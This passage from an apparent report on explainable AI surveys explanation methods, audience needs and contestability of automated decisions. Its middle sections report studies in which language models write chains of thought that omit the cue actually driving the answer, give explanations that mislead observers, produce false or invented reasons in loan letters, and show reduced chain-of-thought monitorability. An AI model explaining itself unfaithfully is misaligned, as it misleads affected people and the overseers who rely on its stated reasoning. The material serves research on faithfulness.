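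But the extra accuracy comes from interactions between inputs, which no additive explanation can convey, according to the study. An organisation that chooses the black box for its last 0.017 of AUC is therefore choosing it for the interactions that these explanations leave out. Even the best reconstruction also misses a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs, whereas an additive model's own curves describe its calculation completely. Because the explanation curves average over many people, the study tests how well they describe the model's overall behaviour. A refused borrower receives the values for her own case, which may differ a lot from the average.

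Selbæk and Hammer attribute some of the loss to inputs that depend on one another, as income and rent do. They proved that if the inputs are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model. To estimate how much of the loss comes from dependence, they rescaled the curves to best fit the model and measured the improvement. On artificial data with correlations of 0.3, the improvement was only about 1–2%, which they consider typical of real tables. At correlations of 0.85, it reached 59% for one kind of neural network.

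Their results on real data suggest that 1–2% is too optimistic. Rescaling raised the share of variation reproduced from 70% to 81% for partial dependence, a relative improvement of about 15%, and from 80% to 82% for SHAP. Some of this improvement may not come from dependence, because rescaling also corrects other errors in the curves.

The same study tested popular scores for explanation quality on pairs of explanations, one intact and one deliberately damaged. A score called faithfulness correlation rated the intact one higher 98% of the time. Two scores that are higher for explanations concentrated on a few inputs rated the damaged one higher about two thirds of the time. Expert ratings can be unreliable too. Sovrano and colleagues produced theirs by starting from ChatGPT's estimates and revising them after reading the literature. They gave exact SHAP values full marks for leaving out irrelevant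 inputs, although Merrick and Taly had shown that one version of these values assigns importance to a job applicant's lifting ability in a model that ignores it.

### What "unfaithful" means for a language model

A language model's account of its own answer contains no numbers to add up, so researchers must test it in other ways. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two influential experiments from 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues added superficial cues to prompts and found that models could follow a cue but write a chain of thought that gave other reasons for the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer.

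*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models without such tampering, by checking their answers to ordinary questions for contradictions. If a model argues that river A is longer than river B, and also that B is longer than A when asked that instead, at least one of its arguments did not determine its answer. Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, did better than other models on these tests but were not entirely faithful.

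The word "unfaithful" means something different in each kind of test:

| What researchers do | When they call the text unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Add a hint to the question | The hint changes the answer, but the text does not mention it |
| Cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake | The answer stays the same |
| Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | The model does worse, so the exact wording mattered |
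| Ask two questions that need opposite answers | The model argues for the same answer to both |
| Show the explanation to an observer, who predicts the answer to a similar question | The explanation leads the observer to the wrong prediction |

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) matches the first three tests to different failures. Adding hints reveals justifications made up for an answer the model has already reached. Cutting the reasoning or adding mistakes to it reveals text that gives the model room to calculate but does not describe the calculation. Rewording the reasoning reveals information hidden in the choice of words. No single test detects all three failures, so a model can pass one test and fail another.

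A model can also fail a test even when its explanation is faithful. If its answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. All five tests compare outputs without looking inside the network, so they can expose an unfaithful explanation but cannot prove that one is faithful. For example, Claude's schoolbook account of addition was wrong even though it fitted the answer.

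### How faithful are recent language models?

Results from hint tests depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single percentage for how often a model mentions hints therefore means little without a description of the hints.

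The broadest recent comparison uses prediction instead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, together with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers repeated this for 7,000 pairs of cases and calculated

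gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation prevents 6 of every 20 errors, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and the conclusions were the same for chains of thought as for explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than those that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outsider lacks.

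At least 63% of the observers' errors remained after they saw the explanations. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Larger models did better than the smallest ones, but size made no clear difference among the leading commercial models. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 misled all five observers in 6.4% of cases, and those from GPT-5.2 did so in 7.7%.

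In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and gave as its reason the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, which the stated principle cannot explain. However, misleading explanations did not usually conceal a social preference. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most misleading about education and occupation, and no more misleading than usual about sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the explanations mislead mainly because the models have trouble putting complicated criteria into words.

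A wrong explanation can also produce correct predictions, as the formula with the group term did, so the gain measures how useful an explanation is to observers and only indirectly whether it is faithful.

For models released since then, most of the evidence comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to October 2026, and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's written reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI's results also suggest that this reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and is better at controlling what it writes. Anthropic's audits consistently find some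 unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as legible but harder to monitor than its predecessors', and does not systematically report on faithfulness.

The developers use different tests, so nobody can rank their models from these reports. But the reports are a reason not to assume that chains of thought will become more faithful as models improve.

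### Choosing a method for the question

The evidence supports different methods for different questions:

| Question | Most reliable approach | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Would this particular change have altered the decision? | Make the change and run the model again | The altered case may be unrealistic |
| Does the model respond to this input at all? | Run the model over a range of values | Too many runs if several inputs act together |
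| How does this case differ from a chosen reference? | Shapley values, with the reference stated | People read them as advice about what to change |
| Which inputs matter across many cases? | SHAP or partial dependence curves, tested on new cases | Interactions are missing, and a dishonest developer can mislead SHAP |
| Which part of an image affected the output? | Grad-CAM or slope maps, followed by altering that part | The map does not show what the network saw there |
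| Why did a language model give this answer? | Treat its explanation as a hypothesis, then change the factors it names and rerun | Factors that nobody thought to test |

Running the model again is the most dependable of these methods because it observes the model's behaviour directly, but it requires access to the model and a specific suspicion to test. Attributions, heat maps and a language model's own account are most useful for suggesting what to test. A refused borrower usually cannot run the lender's model, so the lender or an auditor has to check the explanation before the borrower receives it.

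## What kind of explanation does each audience need?

A lender that has checked an explanation still has to decide how much of it to share, and with whom. The refused customer from the loan example earns £24,000 and owes £15,000. The model estimates her risk of default at 40%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. Five audiences might want that refusal explained, and each would use the explanation differently.

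| Audience | What they must be able to do | Form that serves this | Explanation of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and repair faults | Full breakdown, with access to the model and its training data | Starting from 10%, low income adds 4 points, high debt adds 6 and the combination adds 20 |
| Regulator or auditor | Repeat the decision and check it against the rules | Record of the case, plus results for many cases | Model version, inputs, output and limit, with refusal and error rates for different groups |
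| Loan officer | Decide whether to follow the model this time | Short summary with the model's limits | Risk 40%, limit 20%, because of income and debt together; the model does not know what the debt is for |
| Customer | Check the facts, object, or change something | Plain letter with counterfactuals and a contact | "We would have approved your loan if you had earned £30,000 or owed no more than £11,000" |
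| Public | Judge whether the lender should use the system at all | Published general description | What the model uses, where the limit lies, how many people it refuses and how often it is wrong |

The developer needs the most detail because any part of the model could contain a fault. The extra 20 points for the combination could reflect how borrowers behave, or they could come from a dozen unlucky customers in the training data. To tell which, the developer needs to know how large the joint effect is and how many cases it is based on.

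An auditor can learn little from a single refusal, because the 40% may follow correctly from the recorded inputs even if the model refuses one group far more often than another that repays just as well. The loan officer has the narrower task of spotting exceptions. If the customer shows him that she will pay off most of her debt next week by selling a car, he needs to know that the only debt figure the model used was the total.

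The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted advice on automated decision-making (ADM). Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) suggests that a customer who applies for a loan may need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The period matters because a customer who has just cleared a debt can object only if she knows that the lender used last month's balance.

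In citizens' juries that the ICO helped to commission, most participants said that where a person would normally explain a decision, an AI system's explanation should resemble a human one. A loan officer would probably tell this customer that she has too much debt for her income. Without using numbers, that explanation conveys the joint effect of her debt and income, which her Shapley values of +14 and +16 do not show.

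### Three frameworks

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, part of its guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes six types of explanation. In the loan example, they would answer these questions:

- Rationale: why did the lender refuse?
- Responsibility: who runs the system, and who can review the refusal?
- Data: what information did the lender use, and where did it come from?
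- Fairness: how did the lender guard against bias, and did similar customers get the same answer?
- Safety and performance: how accurate and reliable is the system?
- Impact: what could the decision mean for the customer and for society?

Each type can cover the process (how the lender built and governs the system) or the outcome (what happened in this case). An organisation need not give everyone all six. Attributions, counterfactuals and heat maps mostly supply the rationale, but the Finnish applicant's strongest evidence was about data and fairness. A lender that invests only in explanation software could fail to provide most of the six types.

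*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the properties an explanation should have rather than what it should contain. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs that its intended audience can understand and that correctly reflect how the system works. It should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. A lender whose model was trained only on salaried customers should therefore tell a freelancer that it cannot score her, rather than explain an unreliable score.

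The lender can't determine from either framework how much explanation is enough. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a procedure for deciding. The lender first examines the context: the audience's expertise and available time, the harm the system could do, the law, and whether the business needs explanations for its own operations. Next it finds out what the technical tools can provide. Then it chooses how detailed to make its local and global explanations, taking the costs into account.

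Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds of drawback to providing explanations. Designing explanations takes work, may reduce accuracy and can delay a product. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets or help people game the system. If customers know that the limit is £11,000, some will move debt into a relative's name for a day. Reasons given to one customer act as precedents for the next. Auditors need logs, but privacy rules generally require the lender to delete such data as soon as possible.

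They say that total benefits should exceed total costs, but this test is too weak to find the right level of detail. Suppose a short letter costs £1 and does £10 worth of good, while a long report costs £8 and does £12 worth. Both pass, although the extra pages cost £7 and add only £2 of benefit. The lender would have to compare the benefit of each extra layer of detail with the cost of adding it. Because the lender pays the costs and the benefits go largely to the customer, it also has a reason to underestimate the benefits.

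The frameworks are easiest to use together. The ICO's list helps the lender see what is missing from a letter, NIST's principles help it judge the letter's contents, and the cost procedure helps it decide when to stop. None of them shows whether a particular customer will understand the letter. Phillips and colleagues describe measuring understanding as ongoing work.

ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* carries a notice that the guidance is under review because of a 2025 change in the law. However, the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, includes the advice on automated decisions but not the six types of explanation. NIST's *AI research explainability* still lists the 2021 report as the final version. The report's statement that no known system could hold a two-way conversation about an explanation is out of date, because language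 models have since made such conversations routine.

### What lay people and experts understand

In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) trained a model to detect liver disease from blood tests and compared how five lay people and two doctors rated three presentations of its SHAP values. The first was a chart alone, the second added text that ChatGPT wrote from the chart, and the third added text written with background information about the blood tests and the reader. Participants rated statements such as "The explanation was clear and easy to comprehend" from 1 to 5.

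| Format | Lay people's average rating | Doctors' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Chart with text written for the reader | 3.28 | 4.20 |

With the best text, lay people felt they understood about as much as doctors felt they did with the chart alone. The doctors found the extra text harmless but preferred it short. Seven people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the study measured how well they thought they understood, not whether they were right. A doctor who knows what a high enzyme level means may mistake her understanding of the disease for an understanding of the model.

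ChatGPT also added information that did not come from the model. It told the patient that one enzyme was high, "possibly due to alcohol use", although the data contained only blood tests and basic facts such as age and sex. Including a cause may well make an explanation clearer to readers, but this one came from ChatGPT's general knowledge.

Users' training also affects how easily they can use explanation tools. *CafGa* (2025) presents a program that lets people choose how finely to divide a text before it calculates how much each part influenced a language model. Users with machine-learning expertise generally found it easy, while novices had some difficulty because they first had to learn new concepts.

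A model's inputs can themselves be hard to understand. Rossberg and colleagues built models from the inputs that people found easiest to understand, which they chose using 54 usable responses, or about 14 ratings per input. In the health data, people found hearing in the left ear harder to understand than any of the specialised blood tests, probably because they did not know how to read its scale. An explanation may therefore need to define familiar terms as carefully as technical ones.

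Models built on the clearer inputs lost at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, but their explanations could still be confusing. One explanation listed a customer's two-year contract as a reason to predict that he would stay with his telephone company, but listed his lack of a monthly contract as a reason against that prediction. Nobody with a two-year contract has a monthly one, so the same fact counted both for and against the prediction. The program had split contract type into several yes-or-no inputs, which the explanation presented as separate facts.

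### When a language model writes the letter

A language model can cheaply turn a table of attributions into a letter. Dwiyanti and colleagues paid about two cents per explanation. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing explanation methods, uses a language model to put attribution scores into words but not to give reasons of its own, because the model might make them up.

In *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system, narratives scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, while the SHAP values alone scored 0.56. The narratives covered about 94% of the total SHAP effect, but a narrative can mention an important input and still be wrong about which way that input pushed the decision.

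Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens tested this in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026). They trained models on four datasets, including old German loan applications, and picked 100 people from each dataset who had received an unfavourable decision. Five language models then wrote explanations for these people, using each person's details and the three largest SHAP values. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation so the researchers could compare them with the SHAP table. They checked 100 of these extractions by hand, and 94 were entirely correct.

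On the German loans, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the direction of an input's effect correctly 98% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 60.5% of the time. Even at 98%, the direction was wrong for six of the 300 inputs, so between two and six of the 100 letters contained an error. At that rate, a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year could send thousands of letters that give a false reason.

Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. In the German model, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in an applicant's favour. Both sound like drawbacks, and GPT-4o mini never described either correctly. A customer who believed such a letter might open a checking account and weaken her next application.

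The models also invented reasons when the table contained none. In one dataset, an imagined school assigned remedial classes to any student with at least a 10% predicted risk of failing. The researchers chose this low threshold to get enough cases. For a third of the students they sampled, the three largest inputs all pointed towards passing, so the accurate explanation was that the school intervened even at low risk. Two of the models instead described strengths as weaknesses, writing that some students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

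Such errors can affect some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the model got the direction of the most important input right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the employees' sex would not have helped, because the error depended on their experience.

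Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different problem. When explaining rejections from law school, it told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no role. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, the 38% fell to 10%. The statement was true, but it took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 15% of the less important inputs when the model knew their race and 28% when it did not. Withholding race largely solves this problem, so a lender may need both a more accurate model to write its letters and a prompt without protected characteristics.

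### True explanations that seem to conflict

Suppose the refused customer collects everything the lender has written about her case. The website says that low income alone does not lead to a refusal. Her letter says that she would have got the loan with a higher income. The loan officer's screen shows that low income added 14 points to her risk, while the figure in the developer's notes is 4. All four statements are true, though she could reasonably suspect the lender of changing its story. The website describes people with little debt, the letter assumes her debt stays the same, the screen shows a Shapley value, and the notes separate the effect of low income from the effect of low income and high debt together.

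Phillips and colleagues compare this kind of tailoring to a neuroscience professor explaining a finding differently to a colleague, a student and her parents. They conclude that measures of an explanation's accuracy should allow for different levels of detail. That is sensible as long as the omissions don't mislead the audience. "We refused you because of your debt" suggests that income played no part, whereas "You have too much debt for your income" mentions both and is hardly longer.

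Layered explanations can help people move between versions. The ICO's draft *What rights do people have?* (2026) advises against overly technical explanations and includes an example in which an online retailer gives customers a short summary of how it decides on credit, with a link to more detail. The lender could first tell the refused customer that she has too much debt for her income, then give the two changes that would have reversed the decision, and finally give the risk for all four combinations of income and debt. Each layer would add to the one before without seeming to contradict it. The Shapley values would fit badly into this sequence unless the lender explained how it had calculated them.

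Tailoring can also make an explanation more persuasive without making it more informative. The NIST report opens with an author's father, who trusted his cancer treatment because his oncologist explained it well. He might have trusted it just as much if the explanation had been equally kind but wrong. The language models in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study used more positive than negative words on average, even though every letter reported bad news. A gentle tone isn't wrong in itself, but the customer can't tell from it whether the reasons are true.

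The ICO's guidance adds to this risk by calling the primary aim of an explanation "justifying a particular result" to the person affected. It also says that an explanation should help people challenge decisions. But a lender that is trying to justify a refusal will tend to give the reasons that sound best and leave out the questionable ones, which the customer may need to challenge the decision.

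### Checking the letter against the model

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) automates part of the check. One language model writes an explanation, and another extracts each input's value, direction and rank from it. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table and sends any errors back to the first model. In one example, the program found a text that gave the wrong number for how often a student went out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and put two inputs in the wrong order. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of correction cut the number of unfaithful texts by 90%.

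"Unfaithful" here means that the text disagrees with the SHAP table, which He and Martens assume is right about the model. A letter telling the customer, "Your low income added 14 points to your risk, which was enough on its own to put you over our limit", would pass because the value, direction and rank match the table. But if the lender ran the model once with a smaller debt, it would find that low income alone does not lead to a refusal.

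A letter may also mislead its readers even if every sentence in it is true. The lender could check by showing the letter to people who resemble its customers and asking them whether someone with the same income and little debt would get the loan. Wrong answers would show what the letter had failed to convey. Neither Dwiyanti nor Van den Bulck and their colleagues ran such a test, so their studies cannot show whether readers of the rewritten explanations would answer correctly.

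For a loan model as simple as the one in the example, the lender can write its letters without a language model. A program can run the loan model to confirm the amount, then insert it into a fixed sentence such as "With the same income and debts of no more than £11,000, you would have got this loan". The sentence may sound stiff, but this process cannot misreport a point in the customer's favour as a reason for refusing her.

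## Do explanations help people decide better or challenge a decision?

People can understand an explanation without being able to act on it any better. Researchers who test explanations therefore have to measure separately whether people trust the system more, whether they make better decisions with its help, and whether they can get a wrong decision changed. An explanation that improves one of these can worsen another. For example, after reading a lender's letter, nearly all refused customers might believe the lender treated them fairly, so those refused by mistake would be less likely to challenge the decision.

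### More confident but less accurate

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that closely resembles the refused customer's situation. Staff at the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, and two academics asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five invented credit decisions and paid them for correct answers. An algorithm had decided two applications correctly and wrongly refused three. In one refusal, it used a record of a debt collection that had never happened. In another, it looked only at debt collections and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it overlooked several relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

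Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The table shows how many challenged each wrong refusal and what they thought of the information.

| | All available data, with sources and averages | Factors the algorithm used and their importance | Those factors, with sources and averages | The same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
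| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that overlooked relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt able to challenge wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |

Participants who learned how the algorithm worked were worse at noticing faults in its logic than those who saw only the data, but felt more confident. Belton and colleagues suggest that explaining the logic leads people to check whether the algorithm followed it, instead of asking whether the logic makes sense.

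Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design. The list of all available data compared each fact about the applicant with the average, which would make a very high income stand out, while the other explanations left out facts that the algorithm had not used. But this cannot explain why adding the exact rule cut correct challenges from 71% to 59% in one case and from 36% to 31% in another, since the last two columns differ only in whether the rule was included. Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of them was better than none.

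### AI advice with and without explanations

A loan officer or doctor usually gets a recommendation from an AI system and then makes the final decision. Most experiments have not found that explaining the recommendation helps them follow good advice and reject bad advice.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. They saw models that behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. Participants shown a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them. According to Belton and colleagues, the 2021 version of this research also found that showing people more information can make a model's mistakes harder to notice. These experiments tested readable models,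 not post-hoc explanations, but they suggest that people can follow a model's calculation without knowing when to rely on it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three datasets. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Accepting more recommendations regardless of whether they are right improves decisions only if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the study used an AI about as accurate as its participants.

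Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference between averages by the typical spread of individual results. On this scale, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and 0.46 better than the people alone when the people were better.

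Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People who judged whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the advice is wrong.

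Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This is fairly strong evidence against a large average benefit, but results varied greatly between experiments, so some explanations may still help with some tasks. All the experiments appeared before July 2023, which makes them weak evidence about the explanations that current language models write.

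Later medical research on heat maps has found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed, fewer than one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added. The map's gain, about 7 more correct answers in 875 readings, was not significant and may partly reflect practice, because the map always came last.

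Some studies report a benefit, such as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024). But all the diagnostic advice in that study was correct, so a participant could have scored perfectly by accepting all of it without reading the explanations. Researchers have to include wrong advice to test whether explanations improve people's judgement or just make them more likely to follow the AI.

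### When checking is cheaper than starting again

An explanation can improve a decision if it makes the answer easier to check than to work out again. Suppose someone wants to know whether 8,051 is prime. By hand, she might have to try 23 divisors before finding one that works. If a program outputs "not prime, because 8,051 = 83 × 97", she can check the answer with one multiplication. She doesn't need to know how the program found the factors, so the explanation would be just as useful if it didn't reflect the program's method.

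In the credit experiment, the false debt collection was the only error that participants could check directly. They only needed to compare the applicant's true record with the algorithm's data, and more than 90% challenged the decision. To notice that the algorithm should have considered income, they had to judge for themselves whether the applicant was a good risk. The heat maps of brain scans have the same weakness, because a neurosurgeon still has to read the highlighted region to find out whether the AI is right.

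Whether a check is worth making depends on its cost. A loan officer who wants to keep costs down should check a recommendation if

chance that it is wrong × chance that checking reveals this × cost of the error > cost of checking.

Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, a check catches 80% of these, and each missed error costs £500. A check is then worth £40 on average. The officer should therefore look up a fact mentioned in the explanation if this takes £10 of working time, but should not reassess the application if that takes £60.

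An explanation can also discourage checking. If the officer reads a persuasive explanation and concludes that only 1% of recommendations are wrong, a check will seem worth £4 to him, so he will skip one that costs £10. This may be how explanations led participants in Bansal and colleagues' study to accept bad advice along with good.

A language model can write explanations that are easy to check and ones that are hard to check. If it says that the applicant missed three payments and points to them in her bank statement, the officer can look them up in a minute. If it says that her "overall profile suggests financial strain", he has to assess the whole application to know whether he agrees. Even with the first explanation, he checks only the facts it mentions. The missed payments may be real but irrelevant, for instance if the bank has since admitted that it caused them.

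### Trust and appeals after a court ruling

More trust can be a disadvantage for the person affected by a decision. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

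On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 when they knew how the AI worked and 4.33 when they knew how it had reached its recommendation. The release presents the results as a way for courts to strengthen trust and legitimacy.

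Whether fewer appeals are good depends on which rulings people stop appealing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unfavourable rulings are wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal in each group, correct and wrong. That makes 450 appeals against correct rulings and 50 against wrong ones. If an explanation reduces both numbers by a fifth, it prevents 90 pointless appeals, but 10 more people don't appeal a wrong ruling. A more informative explanation might reduce appeals against correct rulings to 300 and raise those against wrong rulings to 70. Both explanations would lower the average intention to appeal, and the published averages do not separate correct rulings from wrong ones.

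The researchers attribute 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust to participants feeling that the court respected them. This is a concern because a court can show respect with an explanation that contains nothing a litigant could check. If feeling respected is what makes people less willing to appeal, it may discourage those with good grounds as much as those without.

The rulings were also imagined, and a person facing eviction or prison may react differently. There is little evidence from real cases for comparison. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the individuals whose cases went through them.

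Preventing wrong outcomes is only one reason to let people contest rulings. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine explanations of courtroom AI under utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of procedural justice. A utilitarian might welcome any explanation that prevents more pointless appeals than justified ones. Someone who thinks litigants have a right to answer the reasoning against them would object to a reassuring but uninformative explanation, even if the ruling was correct.

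### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

A litigant or borrower who wants to challenge a decision needs evidence. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that common explanation methods cannot supply enough evidence to overturn a decision. They judge each decision by the decision maker's own standards. A lender that wants to lend to people who will repay makes one kind of mistake when it refuses someone who would have repaid. It makes another kind when its model puts an applicant's risk above its limit but her true risk, given the facts the lender considers, is below it. The second mistake can occur even if she would have defaulted through bad luck.

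An explanation computed from the model and the customer's data cannot by itself show whether the model is wrong about who will repay or about the true risk. Suppose two customers have identical files, but only one would repay. They get the same score and the same explanation, because neither the model nor the files contain information about which one will repay. An explanation can describe a calculation accurately even when the calculation is bad.

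Some legal scholars have replied that people can compare the explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that common sense is right, and prove that even then the comparison shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the customer's case. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 20%, and a customer who asked for £5,000 learns from LIME that asking for more would have lowered her risk. She objects that a larger loan can't be easier to repay. These figures are consistent with her objection:

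| Loan | Risk according to the model | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 40% | 40% |
| £6,000 | 35% | 42% |

She is right that the model has a fault, but the fault affects the £6,000 loan. The model's estimate of her own risk is correct, and the lender should refuse both loans.

Counterfactuals have a similar limitation. If another £100 of income would have brought approval, the customer may say that someone who earns £100 more is practically the same as her and should get the same decision. If she is right, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the other person. Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds a few facts which almost always produce the same decision in similar cases. In a footnote, they reject one version of Shapley values because it depends heavily on predictions for people very different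 from the customer.

An input can get a high attribution without being useful for prediction. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained deep learning models and concluded that inputs look important in an explanation mainly because they are salient, not because of how much information they contain about the answer. An explanation that highlights a salient input may therefore draw a customer's attention to the wrong part of her file.

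Still, explanations can be useful evidence when people combine them with other knowledge. In the pneumonia project, for example, doctors knew what to question because they could see the asthma rule, and they used their medical knowledge to work out what was wrong with it.

Weak evidence may also be enough to get a case reopened. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision. Suppose 10% of a lender's refusals are wrong, and that explanations conflict with common sense in 40% of the wrong refusals but only 20% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 refusals, such a conflict would appear in 40 wrong ones and 180 correct ones. If a customer finds one, the probability that her refusal was wrong rises from 10% to about 18%. That could justify asking a loan officer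 to review the file, but not approving the loan immediately. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof is consistent with this, because they also accept that such conflicts can be a starting point for an objection.

### Evidence that can change a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence, one of which is proof of a mistake in the data. If the customer with a low income can prove that she owes £10,000, not the £15,000 on file, the lender can correct the figure and run the model again. Her risk falls from 40% to 14%, and she gets the loan. Nobody has to question the model or explain how it works, but she has to know what data the lender used.

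People can also supply relevant facts that the model didn't use. If a detection program flags an essay for AI cheating, the student can show handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision maker interprets it optimally. In practice, a lender rarely has a model that can weigh whatever a customer sends. The lender also has to allow for customers mostly sending evidence that favours them.

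The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between models from the same Rashomon set. Suppose the lender could have chosen any of 100 equally good models, and 70 would refuse the customer while 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models get it wrong, so a lender that picks one at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her.

However, this is the risk before the lender picks a model, and it does not mean that a particular refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the customer's true risk is above the limit, all 70 models that refuse her are right. The disagreement between models does not prove a mistake, but it shows that her refusal depended partly on an arbitrary choice. That is a good reason to have a person review it, especially if the models are almost evenly split.

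### Discrimination and the choice of counterfactual

An explanation can be much stronger evidence when the complaint is that the model used a fact it should have ignored. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside. Huang and Grote argue that if a rejected job applicant learns he would have got an interview if he had been white, he has grounds to demand a review. He does not need to prove that he would have been good at the job, because the use of his race is itself the fault. For the same reason, the Finnish applicant could challenge his credit score without showing that he would have repaid.

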